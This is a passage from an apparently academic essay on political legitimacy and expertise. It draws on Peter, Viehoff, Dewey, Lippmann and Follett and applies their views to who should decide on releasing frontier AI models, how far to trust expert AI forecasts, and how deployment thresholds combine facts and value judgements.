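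Peter agrees that politics is usually different, because expertise "tends to run out rather quickly". If only expertise could make a directive legitimate, every government decision on a hard question would be illegitimate, which she thinks cannot be right. She compares such decisions to a dispute between two people who do not know which one is in the right. They can appoint an arbitrator and hold each other to the result, even if neither believes the arbitrator will discover who was right. Similarly, where robust expertise is lacking, citizens can hold each other to decisions made by institutions they have agreed on, and legitimacy then depends on this mutual accountability. Peter does not claim that this proves the case for democracy or any other particular system.

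Peter also holds that a decision can lose its legitimacy by ignoring available expertise, even if the people who made it were properly accountable to each other. She developed this view into a hybrid theory in *The Grounds of Political Legitimacy* (2020) and continued it in her 2023 book of the same title. The book raises the case of a democratically elected government that fails to protect its people from climate change.

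Hollebrandse (2025) describes a similar case in *Democracy, Legitimacy and Expertise*, a master's thesis on the book. A head of government is about to lift a lockdown at the unanimous request of parliament when leading epidemiologists warn that many vulnerable people will die. According to Hollebrandse, Peter's theory gives priority to anyone who has superior, uniquely justified knowledge of what should be done, and to the will of the citizens only if nobody has it. On this theory, the epidemiologists would need to know both how the virus will spread and whether preventing those deaths is worth the harm of a longer lockdown.

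Hollebrandse argues that the two grounds of legitimacy are less separate than Peter thinks, and that laypeople should help to identify, scrutinise and control the experts. That seems right, and it raises the problem of who decides whether expertise can settle a question. If the experts decide, they set the limits of their own authority, and if the public decides, its will matters earlier than Peter's theory allows.

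### Viehoff on identifying the expert

Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, argues against expert rule without denying that political experts exist and without using Estlund's acceptability requirement. He starts from a version of Raz's view, on which an expert's authority is supposed to compensate for a failing in the person who obeys, such as poor judgement. It can do this only if obeying does not require the ability the person lacks. Someone who cannot tell good investments from bad ones gains little from a policy of obeying good investors if he can't tell good investors from bad ones either.

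So the person who obeys must be able to identify the expert reliably. Viehoff's point is that a policy meant to help someone must be one that person can use. He does not think that we can have a reason to do something only if we can tell that we have it. Political authority also requires that most citizens be able to identify the same expert as worth obeying, because a law claims to bind nearly everyone in a territory.

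People often identify experts by their record. Someone who cannot make shoes can still tell whether a pair fits, and people with different ideas about medicine can see which doctor's patients recover. But Viehoff argues that checking the answer to a moral question takes the same ability as finding it. A citizen can judge someone's past moral decisions only by her own considered moral views, so citizens with different views will pick different experts, and none of those experts will have authority over the whole community. Some useful traits, such as freedom from bias, are easier to agree on, but too many people have them for those traits to single out a ruler.

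Perhaps citizens could follow experts without knowing why they should. Children obey their parents because they are their parents, without checking whether they have good judgement, and benefit from doing so. A society might have a custom of obeying the graduates of some academy, who happen to be wise. Viehoff doubts that this would last, because power and money would attract people who wanted the degree and not the wisdom, and citizens who did not know that the graduates' wisdom was the reason to obey them would not notice when to stop. Courts and social workers supervise parents, but in politics there is usually no outside party able to step in.

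The argument has an advantage over Estlund's because it depends on what actual citizens can recognise and needs no account of which points of view are qualified. But it also depends more on circumstances. A small community whose members all recognised the same sage might meet both conditions. Viehoff accepts this but thinks it matters little, because modern societies are not like that.

Viehoff's argument is also mainly about experts who claim to know what people should do all things considered. He describes a doctor on a plane who tells another passenger how to resuscitate someone. The passenger ought to do what the doctor says because the doctor says it. But the doctor's authority depends on the passenger's existing duty to save the sick person's life, and the doctor may know no more than anyone else about when people have such duties. Similarly, if a democracy has imposed a duty to limit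 the spread of a disease, its chief scientist might have authority over how to fulfil it. Viehoff does not regard this as a central case of political authority, because the scientist is not deciding how much weight to give the disease against other concerns.

Knowledge could also be a reason for giving someone an office, even if the duty to obey that office has a different source. Viehoff denies that experts deserve to hold office. They may deserve recognition, but a Nobel Prize or "a framed note of congratulations" would serve as well. He accepts that reliability is one reason for choosing an office-holder. Citizens who already have a duty to obey the office will benefit from a reliable office-holder even if they cannot tell that she is reliable. Whoever appoints her must be able to tell, and must weigh reliability against the value of making decisions as equals.

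### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. A citizen has to make many decisions of equal importance. She gets 60 per cent of them right by herself, 90 per cent right when she follows a true expert, and 40 per cent right when she follows a false one. If *p* is the share of cases in which she picks the true expert, deferring improves her results only if

0.9*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) > 0.6

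which means that *p* must be greater than 0.4. Deference pays only if she picks the true expert more than 40 per cent of the time.

| How often she picks the true expert | How often she decides correctly by deferring |
|---|---|
| 20% | 50% |
| 40% | 60% |
| 60% | 70% |
| 80% | 80% |

This is less demanding than it sounds. With one true expert and one false one, she could choose between them by tossing a coin and still be right 65 per cent of the time. With one true expert and two false ones, she would be right only about 57 per cent of the time if she chose at random, which is worse than deciding alone. A few additional convincing impostors can therefore turn deference from a good policy into a bad one, even if the true expert is just as reliable as before.

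The result may seem to conflict with Viehoff's claim that people usually need to be considerably more reliable at identifying the expert than at judging the matter themselves. Here, picking the true expert 40 per cent of the time is enough for a citizen who is right 60 per cent of the time alone. The threshold is this low because false experts are assumed to be right in 40 per cent of cases. If they were always wrong, she would have to pick the true expert more than two-thirds of the time. The threshold also rises with her own ability. If she were right 75 per cent of the time alone, she would need to pick the true expert more than 70 per cent of the time, even with false experts who were right in 40 per cent of cases.

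But this calculation only addresses whether to trust an expert. It leaves out whether the expert has a right to demand obedience, so Darwall's objection applies however favourable the numbers are. A citizen who picks the true expert 80 per cent of the time gains 20 percentage points by deferring, and would be unwise not to. That does not show that the expert may fine her for refusing, or that she owes the expert an explanation. Nor does a small or negative gain show that she is free to disobey. A driver who judges safe speeds better than the legislature still has to keep to the speed limit. Rondel (2012) makes a related criticism of Raz in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, arguing that the soundness of democratic decisions cannot fully explain their authority.

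### What Peter's conditions would require for AI

Suppose evaluators discover a simple way to remove the safeguards from several developers' newest models. Every developer has a strong reason not to release a model with this defect, but none wants to delay while its competitors go ahead. A respected testing body then announces that nobody should release a model until a particular repair is in place. Peter's conditions may be met if the body's members plainly know that the repair works and each developer would comply if the others did. The developers already had a reason to hold back together, and the announcement activates that reason. On her view, the announcement could then bind them even if the testing body had no mandate.

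The case would be very different if the repair removed most of the danger but also made the models much less useful to doctors. The testing body may know both facts better than anyone else, but it has no comparable expertise in whether the remaining danger is worth accepting for the medical benefit. A developer or a patient could therefore validly contest its instruction. Peter would look to mutual accountability for a decision like that.

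Most release decisions probably resemble the second case. Like the doctor on Viehoff's plane, technical experts could still have authority over part of the decision. If a legislature had imposed a duty to keep a certain kind of dangerous help from the public, evaluators might be able to tell developers which test would show whether a model provides it. They would be directing how developers fulfil the duty, not deciding how much danger justifies it.

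Peter's account also limits what elected officials may do. Suppose independent tests consistently show that a model gives substantial help with making a weapon, but a government approves its release on the grounds that it does not. The government could not defend this just by saying that voters had elected it, because it would be ignoring available expertise. It might be able to defend accepting the danger if it admitted the danger existed and had the standing to accept it for others.

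### How well experts forecast AI

Officials who decide on a release may also want to know how soon more capable models will arrive and what people will do with them. How far they should defer to experts on these questions depends on how reliable expert forecasts are. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects forecasts from AI scientists, policy researchers and people in industry. It compares them with forecasts from the public and from superforecasters, who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments.

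The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026) describes a wave of questions about how AI will change AI research. The institute asked them because some experts believe that using AI to improve AI development will lead to an explosion of capabilities. If those experts are right, forecasts based on the past pace of progress could all be too low. The forecasters' errors would then run in the same direction, like those of Caplan's voters, and would not cancel out.

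An error shared by experts would not show that anyone else could do better. Raz's test is comparative, and a minister who knows little about AI might underestimate progress by even more. But a shared error would weaken the case for treating expert forecasts as pre-emptive. A minister with good evidence that experts underestimate progress could sensibly assume that it would be somewhat faster than the median expert expected. She would then be using the forecast as evidence and correcting it with her own judgement, when a pre-emptive reason is supposed to replace that judgement.

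Forecasts of the more distant future are harder to use. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covered a forecasting round in which panelists predicted AI's effects on society by 2040 and the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Nobody can check such forecasts soon enough to help an official who must decide about a release now.

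Forecasters also choose different events to predict. The AI Futures group predicts when there will be an "Automated Coder", an AI that the leading AI company would rather keep for coding than its human software engineers. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that its timelines had shortened slightly. An AI could replace programmers well before it matched people at most other work, so two forecasters can agree even if one's date for an Automated Coder is earlier than the other's date for AGI. But experts also disagree when they answer the same questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about their speed and scale.

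An official who wants to defer therefore has to choose whom to defer to, which is the problem Viehoff raised. Records of past accuracy help with short-range forecasts, but nobody has a record of predicting the 2040s. The answer to one LEAP question, about the pace of AI progress up to 2030, also depends on what the panel itself says at the end of that year, so the experts' later opinions will be the standard for judging their forecasts. Experts' views can also be misreported. The institute revised its first report after readers pointed out that it had misdescribed the answers to this question. Panelists had predicted what share of the panel would later choose each description of AI progress, not how likely each description was to come true.

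These problems affect tests of an existing model much less than predictions of its effects on society. An evaluator who reports that a model helps novices with a dangerous task is describing something that already exists, and another team with access to the model can repeat the test. Specialists disagree about how to score some tests, but evaluators can still build a record that other people can check, as customers can check a shoemaker's.

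The social effects of releasing a model depend on how employers, criminals, rival developers and governments respond, and may take years to appear. Even then, nobody can observe what would have happened without the release. Skill at getting a model to reveal dangerous abilities would also be little preparation for predicting these effects, which takes different knowledge. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) drew on a team from institutions that included the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and the Yale School of Management. If an evaluator has often found dangerous abilities, officials have good reason to believe her next test result, but hardly any reason to prefer her guess about unemployment to an economist's.

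## Dewey on public offices and the claims that bind them

Even the most reliable evaluator needs a source for its power to stop a release. Raz sought that source in the benefit to the person who obeys. The American philosopher John Dewey (1927), in *The Public and Its Problems*, started instead from the people who take no part in a decision but have to live with its results. He thought that political power exists to look after them. Whoever holds that power has an office, a position whose powers come with a function and duties to those affected.

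The book grew out of lectures Dewey gave at Kenyon College in Ohio in January 1926. He was partly answering the journalist Walter Lippmann, who had argued that ordinary citizens could not do what democratic theory expected of them. Dewey discusses experts only after more than a hundred pages, and what he says about them depends on his earlier account of officers.

### How private dealings create a public

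Dewey calls a conversation between two people private because its results normally stay between them. If the two are merchants planning to monopolise a market, many people who took no part in it will pay more for what they buy. The conversation is then a public matter, even if it took place behind closed doors, because it affects so many others.

When Dewey calls something a public matter, he is not claiming that a government would handle it well. Private acts can be good for everyone, as when a rich person endows a library, and public acts can be terrible, as many wars have been.

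Dewey uses blood feuds to show how a public forms. At one time, an injured person took his own revenge, and nobody else considered it their business. But relatives on both sides joined in, and the quarrel could go on for generations and harm whole families. Once people recognised this, they had a common interest in preventing it, so they introduced ways of settling quarrels and chose people to look after the new rules.

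Dewey defines the public as everyone affected by the indirect consequences of other people's dealings seriously enough that those consequences need to be controlled. He admits that "seriously enough" is vague, but thinks consequences matter more when they reach far in space or time, when they recur regularly, and when they can't be undone. A child who misses an education can rarely make up for it later, which helps to explain why states set rules for parents about schooling. A dental appointment mainly concerns the dentist and the patient, but dentistry affects so many people that examining and licensing dentists becomes a public matter.

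New technology is hard to fit into this account. Dewey thought that states mostly take over activities once they are old and familiar, such as roads, and leave inventing to private people. He noticed that inventions create new publics before any institution exists to serve them, while the officials of older institutions hold on to their power. A frontier AI model is new, so by his description officials are likely to leave it alone. But some of the harm it might do would be irreparable, which is a reason to control it. Dewey treats these considerations as matters of degree, so a serious enough risk of irreparable harm could outweigh the novelty.

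### Officers and their function

A public can act only through individual people. When socialists of Dewey's time wanted to take industry out of private hands, he replied that "the public has no hands except those of individual human beings". When a state passes a law or enforces a contract, it does so through officers, Dewey's term for people such as legislators, judges and sheriffs.

Dewey thought that most political philosophers had explained the authority of officers by tracing the law to a will, such as God's or that of the people as a whole. But anyone can ask why that will should count for more than their own, and he thought the usual answers ended in either brute force or mysticism. His own answer is that officers have authority because some consequences need controlling. For example, a judge may fine a factory owner for pouring waste into a river because of what the waste does to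 people downstream, whether or not she is wiser than the owner.

Dewey compared laws to the banks of a river, which direct the current without giving it orders. The comparison suits rules of the road, where being able to predict what others will do matters more than which rule they follow. It suits crimes less well. Dewey said that even criminal law only states conditions and what may follow if someone breaks them, which would make a thief a person who took a risk and lost. Darwall would object that the thief has also wronged somebody, who has standing to complain. The river comparison does not explain that complaint, though Dewey's writings on ethics partly do.

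For most of history, according to Dewey, people gained power for reasons that had little to do with serving the public. Old men ruled because they were old, and generals because they had won battles, although governing in peacetime takes different abilities. Ruling families stayed in power largely because they already had it. Dewey regarded some ancient Greek states and the Chinese examination system as exceptions, and he wanted the public to choose officers for their capacity to do the job. But an officer's power belongs to the office, so a retired judge can't sentence anyone, even if she knows more law than her successor.

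An ambitious expert could exploit a gap in this account. In a footnote, Dewey says he uses "officer" for anyone who performs a certain function, so that even parents are officers of the family's interest, although nobody appointed them. If performing the function were enough, an expert who was already protecting the public could claim an officer's powers without asking anyone, which would repeat the expert/boss fallacy. Dewey closes the gap, at least for democracies, in the book's fifth chapter, *Search for the Great Community*, where he says that government cannot serve its community unless the community shares in selecting its governors and determining their policies. An officer therefore needs both a public function and some connection to the community's choice.

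### The officer's dual capacity

Officers are still private people, with families, friends and careers. Dewey says every officer has a "dual capacity", since she can use the same power to serve the public or a private interest. He thinks the most serious problem of government comes from this.

Dewey lists causes of failure less dramatic than bribery, including the ease of routine, the difficulty of finding out what the public needs, and the desire for immediate and visible results. An honest safety inspector might spend her time on hazards that are easy to count, because a long list of violations looks like good work. Experts seem particularly prone to this, since a specialist may believe that the problems her methods can solve are the important ones.

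Private motives sometimes produce public benefits. Medieval English kings extended the reach of their own courts partly to raise money, and the result was a common system of justice. But Dewey did not think anyone should rely on such accidents. He thought holding office could broaden people's outlook, but he did not expect it to transform them. The best most officers can manage, in his view, is to let the public interest dominate their other desires. He called institutions representative when they include special measures to make this happen. On this view, an official's private interests are a less serious fault than the failure to arrange for the public interest to win when the two conflict.

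### Claims that bind both sides

Suppose a health inspector orders a café to close. The owner has to obey, but she may demand to know which rule she has broken and insist that the inspector lift the order once she has fixed the problem. This is an example of reciprocity, the condition that anyone whose position lets them make claims on others must answer to those people's claims in turn.

Dewey's ethical writings provide a basis for this condition. *Ethics* (Dewey and Tufts, 1908), a textbook whose chapters on duty and on rights Dewey wrote, emphasises the social character of duties and treats rights and obligations as correlative. Reciprocity requires that the inspector's right to close the café give her duties of her own, whereas "correlative" might mean only that one person's right goes with another's duty, in this case the owner's duty to close. The idea of an office explains how her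 right can give her duties. She has her power in order to protect customers, so she can't consistently claim the power while rejecting its purpose.

Dewey returned to the subject of duty in the 1932 edition of the *Ethics*. According to *Duties and the Ethical Space of Claims in Dewey’s 1932 Ethics*, its twelfth chapter is meant to explain what distinguishes the Right from the Good and the Virtues. Treating the Right separately suggests that what people can claim from someone is not simply whatever would do them the most good. Mrs Montgomery's doctor was trying to help her by not mentioning the risk of a vaginal birth, but she had a claim to be told about it.

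*Duties and the Ethical Space of Claims in Dewey's 1932 Ethics* also raises the puzzle of why Dewey called William James's treatment of obligation "the simplest and best" early in his career but never used it again in his own writings. James held that any demand a person actually makes creates some obligation to meet it. Whatever Dewey's reasons, this view would not suit a theory of office, because it would give a passer-by who told the café to close the same kind of claim as the inspector. The inspector's claim has to come from her relation to the owner and the customers.

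A single relation can support claims in both directions. A father's responsibility for his daughter entitles him to send her to bed, and it also gives her a claim on him for food and care, though she is too young to enforce it. In the second chapter of *The Public and Its Problems*, Dewey says that the public tends to intervene when the parties to a transaction are unequal and the weaker one is likely to suffer, and children are his main example. Citizens can do more for themselves than children can, and in the same chapter Dewey says that a state keeps its integrity only if citizens constantly watch and criticise their officials.

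Combining these remarks into a principle of reciprocity is a reconstruction that *The Public and Its Problems* does not itself make, and it draws on an unusual reading of the book. Kirstine Zinck Pedersen (2020), in *John Dewey on Public Office and Representative Democracy*, presents Dewey as a theorist of office, for whom a role carries duties distinct from the personal morality of whoever fills it. She notes that one of the most influential modern studies of his politics never mentions public office. Her evidence includes a 1918 essay on Thomas Hobbes and a lecture on government that Dewey gave in China, in which he said that the main problem was to stop officials from using their power for selfish ends.

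Pedersen makes a good case that office matters throughout Dewey's political thought. But she focuses mostly on the officer's duty to represent the public interest, and an officer could fulfil that duty while refusing to explain herself to anyone. The claim that officers must also answer to the people affected depends on adding the correlative rights in the *Ethics* and the watchful citizens in the 1927 book. This seems a fair extension of Dewey's views, though a defender of expert rule could accept his account of function and reject the extension.

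### What experts find and what the public judges

Dewey states the case for expert rule quite forcefully before he replies to it. According to this argument, the important questions of his day, such as sanitation, housing, transport and the scientific adjustment of taxes, were technical, and counting votes could no more settle them than it could build an engine. He answers that this is true of much administration but leaves out the conflicts that people have to settle before the technical work can begin. Engineers can design a sewer, for example, but a city has to decide which districts get one first and who pays for it.

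Dewey also thought that the argument for expert rule undermined itself. If ordinary people were as ignorant, biased and jealous as its supporters claimed, they would hardly submit quietly to government by intellectuals. The experts would need allies, and could either become the tools of big business or join with the public and give it a share in government. This prediction may be too neat, since many countries have let central bankers set interest rates without a revolt. But legislatures set up most of those central banks and can change their powers, so the arrangement is closer to an alliance with the public than to rule by experts.

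Dewey's more important objection is that experts who formed a separate ruling class would lose some of the knowledge that made them worth listening to. The person wearing a shoe, he says, knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. Similarly, experts cut off from everyone else would not know the needs they were supposed to serve, and would come to have private interests and private knowledge, "which in social matters is not knowledge at all". He warns that any government by experts in which the masses could not tell the experts what they needed would be an oligarchy run for the few.

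Estlund is willing to grant that experts would govern better, but Dewey doubts that they would for long. His objection is therefore easier to test than Estlund's, but also easier to get around, because an expert government could use opinion polls and interviews to learn about people's troubles without giving them any votes. Dewey anticipates something like this when he says that people must inform the experts in ways that "force the administrative specialists to take account of the needs". A government could learn from polls what troubles people and still have no particular reason to do anything about it.

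The shoemaker example has limits. A shoe has one wearer, but a new road may help one neighbourhood and ruin another, so somebody has to weigh the complaints. People also can't always tell what is harming them. A family drinking from a contaminated well might notice only that the children are often ill. Dewey himself wrote that people in industrial societies suffer many consequences without being able to trace their origins. So people sometimes need an expert to tell them that they have a problem.

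Dewey therefore assigns inquiry to experts, who find the facts that policies depend on and make them known. The public must be able to judge how the results bear on common concerns, but it does not need the skill to do the research. This fits the division between a finding and a decision fairly well.

The division is less clear in Dewey's text than this suggests. He says in one place that expertise is easiest to acquire in administration and execution, but a few pages later he says that experts show their expertise in discovering facts, not in framing or executing policies. Perhaps the best way to reconcile these claims is that an engineer may run the waterworks very well, but she runs it as an officer, under policies she did not set as an engineer.

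Expert officers also face the question of whose interest to serve. Pedersen contrasts Dewey with the sociologist Max Weber, for whom different offices have different ends, such as the scientist's pursuit of knowledge, and need not all represent a general public interest. Weber's view is a useful corrective to Dewey's for anyone whose job is to report facts. An evaluator who shaded her results because she thought the public would be better off believing something else would be serving the public interest as she saw it but failing in the duties of her office. Dewey can accommodate this by saying that the public's interest in her office is that she report what she finds.

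Dewey thought nobody could know how well ordinary people would judge policy until inquiry and publicity had replaced secrecy and propaganda. He pointed out that a mechanic can talk about ohms and amperes, which Isaac Newton could not do, because the mechanic lives in a society that has already worked these things out. So people of average ability can use knowledge they could never have discovered.

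Caplan's survey evidence is a problem for this hope, since some of the facts people got wrong were already public, so publishing facts is evidently not enough. Dewey would probably agree, since he thought print did little until people had talked the matter over face to face, and he valued voting largely for the discussion that comes before it. But his answer to Caplan then depends on how good that discussion is.

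### Four tests of an office

Dewey never drew up a checklist for judging whether someone holds power legitimately, but his account supplies material for four tests:

- Function: does the holder have this power for a public purpose?
- Answerability: does the holder have to answer to those affected?
- Voice: can those affected make their needs known in a way the holder has to take into account?
- Withdrawal: can the public, or a body acting for it, take the power back?

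The function test has the clearest basis in the text, because Dewey defines officials by their job of looking after the interests of those affected. The voice test comes almost directly from his warning about a class of experts. Answerability relies on the reconstruction of reciprocity and on his demand that citizens watch their officials.

The test of withdrawal has the weakest support. *The Public and Its Problems* discusses it mainly when reporting James Mill's view that frequent elections and short terms would align rulers' interests with the people's. Dewey considered Mill's theory oversimplified, and elsewhere in the book he complained that party machines and slogans usually decided elections. But two of his other commitments lead to the same test. He thought any officer might use her power for private ends, so the public needs some remedy when she does. He also wanted people to treat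 policies as working hypotheses and revise them after seeing the results, which is hard if nobody can change the powers of the person who carries them out.

To see how the tests work, imagine that a legislature gives a board of dentists the power to license other dentists. The power has a public purpose, since patients can't easily judge a dentist's training, but the board's members also have a private interest in keeping competitors out. If they made the examination much harder than patient safety required, they would be using a public power for a private end, and their expertise would make this hard for outsiders to detect. Requiring the board to give reasons to rejected applicants and to patients would help, as would hearing from people in towns with no dentist, who might reasonably prefer a slightly less qualified one to none. If the board kept abusing its position, the legislature could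 change its powers or replace its members.

Withdrawal need not be quick or easy. Judges who feared losing their jobs after every unpopular ruling would do their work badly. An office could pass the withdrawal test if its holder could be removed only for serious misconduct, or if a legislature could later change the office itself. A board that passes all four tests can still make a wrong decision, such as failing a good dentist. If it passes only some of them, its orders are not automatically void, but there is a definite reason to reform it. Someone who fails the function test is in a different position, because a person with no public function has no public office to reform.

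### Lippmann's case for expert administration

Lippmann doubted the public's attention as much as its intelligence. As Pedersen recounts, he attacked the idea of an "omnicompetent" citizen who could judge any subject rationally once given the facts. In *Public Opinion* (1922), he argued that people think in stereotypes and that the press distorts what it reports. In *The Phantom Public* (1925), he described the public as inexpert, only intermittently curious, slow to take an interest and easily diverted. He concluded that experts and other insiders would have to manage the flow of knowledge on which government depends.

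The strongest form of the argument for letting experts decide rests on people's limited time and training, and doesn't require contempt for them. Someone who works all day and raises children has perhaps an hour or two a week for politics, and modern government makes thousands of decisions in that week. Even an economist or a physicist is a layperson on most of them. On this view, if people with the time and training to make these decisions don't make them, they will fall to people who offer only slogans.

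Dewey agreed with much of this. He reviewed *The Phantom Public* sympathetically, acknowledged his debt to Lippmann in a footnote, and in *Search for the Great Community* accepted that belief in the omnicompetent individual was an illusion. Some of his own examples supported Lippmann's case. The tariff ran to scores of pages of rates, and he guessed that not one voter in a thousand read them. Deciding what to do with the US government's wartime nitrogen plant at Muscle Shoals involved science, agriculture, industry and finance, and he thought the difficulty had paralysed the legislators too.

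Lippmann took this evidence to show what the public is like, while Dewey took it to show what happens when a public cannot recognise itself. Dewey thought this happened because the consequences of industrial life are so numerous and tangled that people can't tell which of them they share with whom. The remedy would then be better inquiry and communication, and putting experts in charge might make matters worse by giving the public even less reason to organise.

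Pedersen suggests a less familiar source of the disagreement. Lippmann treated a person's private self as the real one and public roles as façades, so public opinion could only be a collection of private opinions. Dewey thought that a person acting as a voter or a judge was just as real as the same person at home, and could learn to consider interests other than her own. This doesn't show that Dewey was right, because whether voters actually act as officers is a question of fact. Juries are probably his best evidence, since they consist of ordinary people, most of whom seem to take the role seriously. Lippmann could reply that a jury has one case, hears the evidence in full and has nothing else to do until it reaches a verdict, while a voter has none of these advantages. That is a strong reply about mass elections, but a much weaker argument against asking citizens to judge a single question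 under conditions like a jury's.

Lippmann's proposal also faces the problem of dual capacity. Experts who manage what everyone else knows would be well placed to hide their own mistakes. They would know more than voters but have the same human weaknesses, and the people best able to catch them would often be their colleagues. Dewey's case for public oversight requires only that the public's interests differ from those of the people it oversees, not that the public be wise.

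### Follett's joint inquiry

Mary Parker Follett, an American writer on politics and management and contemporary of Dewey's, was suspicious of any arrangement in which experts supply the facts and other people then decide. She thought this left the public with two bad options, deferring to experts or resenting them. In her view, an expert's specialism was valuable because of its relation to the rest of society, and experts could understand that relation only by working things out with the people concerned.

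Follett's example is an electrician who comes to wire her house. She says how she wants it done, and he points out mechanical difficulties. She suggests another way, and he says the state's fire regulations forbid it. He then proposes a plan, which she rejects as ugly or inconvenient. They keep talking until they find a plan that works mechanically, complies with the law and satisfies her.

In Dewey's example, the customer reports a pain and the shoemaker finds the remedy. Follett's example improves on this by having the homeowner and the electrician each change what the other is looking for. The homeowner may not have known what she wanted until she heard what was possible, and the electrician would not have looked for the final plan if she had accepted his first one. Experts who skip this exchange can miss facts as well as preferences, as British officials apparently did after the Chernobyl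 disaster when they disregarded what Cumbrian sheep farmers knew about their own land.

But the conversation goes so well partly because it is her house. If she and the electrician never agreed, she could send him away. A public decision belongs to millions of people, some of whom want incompatible things. Talking longer will sometimes reveal a plan that suits everyone, and Follett was right that people give up on this too early. When it doesn't, somebody still has to decide, and joint inquiry by itself does not determine who.

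Having experts and the public produce the facts together also carries a risk, because a powerful group might bargain over a finding it dislikes. An electrician can negotiate about where the wires go, but not about how much current they will carry before they catch fire. Dewey's division of labour protects such findings better. Follett's approach seems more useful for choosing which questions to investigate and which options to consider, where experts working alone are most likely to leave something out.

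### Diagnosis without a design

Dewey may frustrate readers who want to know what institutions would satisfy him. In *Search for the Great Community*, he declines to explain how the conditions for an effective public might come about, and says that until they exist it is "somewhat futile" to consider what political machinery would suit them. He expected the right conditions to produce their own political forms. Pedersen, who is sympathetic to Dewey, concedes that he was reluctant to detail the special measures meant to keep officers loyal and was more eager to write about education.

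This is a serious weakness. A better-educated public would have designed a better office, but that does not stop an official who is using a public power for private ends now. Dewey's hopes for local communities do not solve the problem either. He thought that democracy had to begin in face-to-face discussion among neighbours, but he also described the First World War as proof that the actions of comparatively few people can affect the whole world, with no political organisation on the same scale. It is much less clear how neighbours could act on a danger from another continent than how they could discuss it.

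Dewey preferred to say what institutions have to achieve and let people experiment with how to achieve it. His reason was principled. Publics differ across times and places, and he thought that people who believed in a single correct form of state had repeatedly imposed ready-made constitutions where they didn't fit. His approach is reasonable, but somebody also has to propose something to try.

A better reply comes from Dewey's view of the citizen. He says that a voter is an officer of the public, just as a senator or a sheriff is, and has the same dual capacity, since she may vote for the public good or for what will make her richer. Pedersen reads this as the centre of Dewey's theory of democracy. On this reading, citizens have a job and need training and support to do it, and a state that does not provide them is defective. So the theory does give a designer some guidance. Public officials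 need a defined task, relevant information and enough time, and if citizens are officers, they need these too. Some current forms of public deliberation try to supply them.

The reply has its own difficulties, because citizens must both report where their own shoes pinch, as in the shoemaker example, and vote on behalf of everyone, as their office requires. Someone whose town would lose its only factory under a new law could describe the town's situation in the discussion and then vote for what seems best overall, but that would be a lot to expect of her.

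The voter's office also does badly on the four tests. Because the ballot is secret, nobody can ask her to account for her vote, and she keeps the right to vote even if she uses it carelessly. An epistocrat like Brennan could use this to argue that if voting is a public office, the public should remove incompetent voters as it would remove an incompetent sheriff.

Dewey's best answer is that excluding voters would deprive the government of information it needs. A bad sheriff's replacement can do everything the sheriff did, but no one can fully replace a group of citizens as witnesses to their own troubles, and officials who no longer needed their votes would have less reason to listen. Whoever held the power to remove voters would also be tempted to use it against their own critics. These reasons support giving everyone a vote, but they do not show that all votes should count equally, since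 people with one vote could still report their troubles if graduates had two. Anyone who wants to reject Mill's extra votes therefore needs a further argument, either from fairness or from the hidden biases Estlund describes.

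## What goes into a deployment threshold

Dewey gave the finding of facts to experts and the judging of policy to the public. A deployment threshold makes that division hard to keep because it combines many facts and judgements in what may look like a single number. Some deployment thresholds are capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that require specified safeguards or a halt. Others are risk thresholds, which are levels of expected harm, based on likelihood and severity, that the people who set them will not accept. Either way, somebody has to choose which harms count, choose and run tests for them, work out how much danger the results imply, and decide how much is too much and what happens to a model that crosses the threshold.

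### Which harms count

Specialists can say whether a harm is possible and how a model might contribute to it. Deciding whether that kind of harm should stop a release is a value judgement, which people can revise without learning anything new about the models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) offers guidance to companies and governments that want to set such limits. Its November 2024 draft covered only dangerous capabilities that malicious people could exploit, such as help with biological weapons. Three months later, it also covered harms such as large-scale discrimination, mainly because of new policy proposals and comments from workshop participants.

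Once people agree on a harm, somebody still has to choose how to count it. The US National Research Council's *Understanding Risk*, a 1996 study of how government agencies describe hazards, gives an example from coal mining. Between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths per million tons of coal fell a great deal, while accidental deaths per thousand miners rose slightly. Both figures are correct, but a government that needs a certain amount of coal has reason to use the first, and a miners' union has reason to use the second. Even a plain count of deaths involves a value judgment, since it gives a motorcyclist who dies in a crash the same weight as the pedestrian he hits. An AI developer would face a similar choice if harm per user fell but total harm rose because the number of users grew.

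### What to compare a model with

In the trial of novices described earlier, only one of two groups may use the model. Evaluators are the right people to judge how many participants they need, how closely the stand-in task resembles the real one, and whether to test a version of the model without its safeguards. But the result also depends on what the other group may use. According to Raman and colleagues, such studies typically let that group search the internet. Evaluators could also allow it textbooks that are not online, or an older AI model.

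Comparing a new model with older ones is a fair way to measure how much risk its release would add. Raman and colleagues object to relying on this comparison alone, because if each model is allowed to be slightly riskier than the last, total risk can keep rising while each increase looks small.

The people of Chester, Pennsylvania, made a similar complaint about a proposed plant for decontaminating soil. The state intended to assess the plant's extra health risk. But Chester already had two oil refineries, a trash incinerator and other hazardous sites, and its representatives argued that residents were bearing more than their share. As the National Research Council recounts, the regional office of the federal Environmental Protection Agency agreed to assess the city's pollution as a whole. Both assessments could be accurate, so the choice between them depends on whether the question is how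 much risk one plant adds or how much pollution residents should have to tolerate in total.

Statistical conventions also affect who has to prove what. Researchers normally assume that a treatment has no effect until they have strong evidence that it does. The National Research Council points out that this places a greater burden of proof on people who want to restrict a hazardous activity than on people who want to pursue it. In a small trial, for example, 4 of 20 people might succeed at the task without the model and 8 of 20 with it. The success rate has doubled, but by the usual standard the difference is not statistically significant, and a hurried official could easily read "no significant effect" as "safe". Demanding strong evidence makes more sense for a journal that wants to avoid publishing false discoveries than for a regulator, who may do just as much damage by missing a real effect.

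### Three measurements of one model

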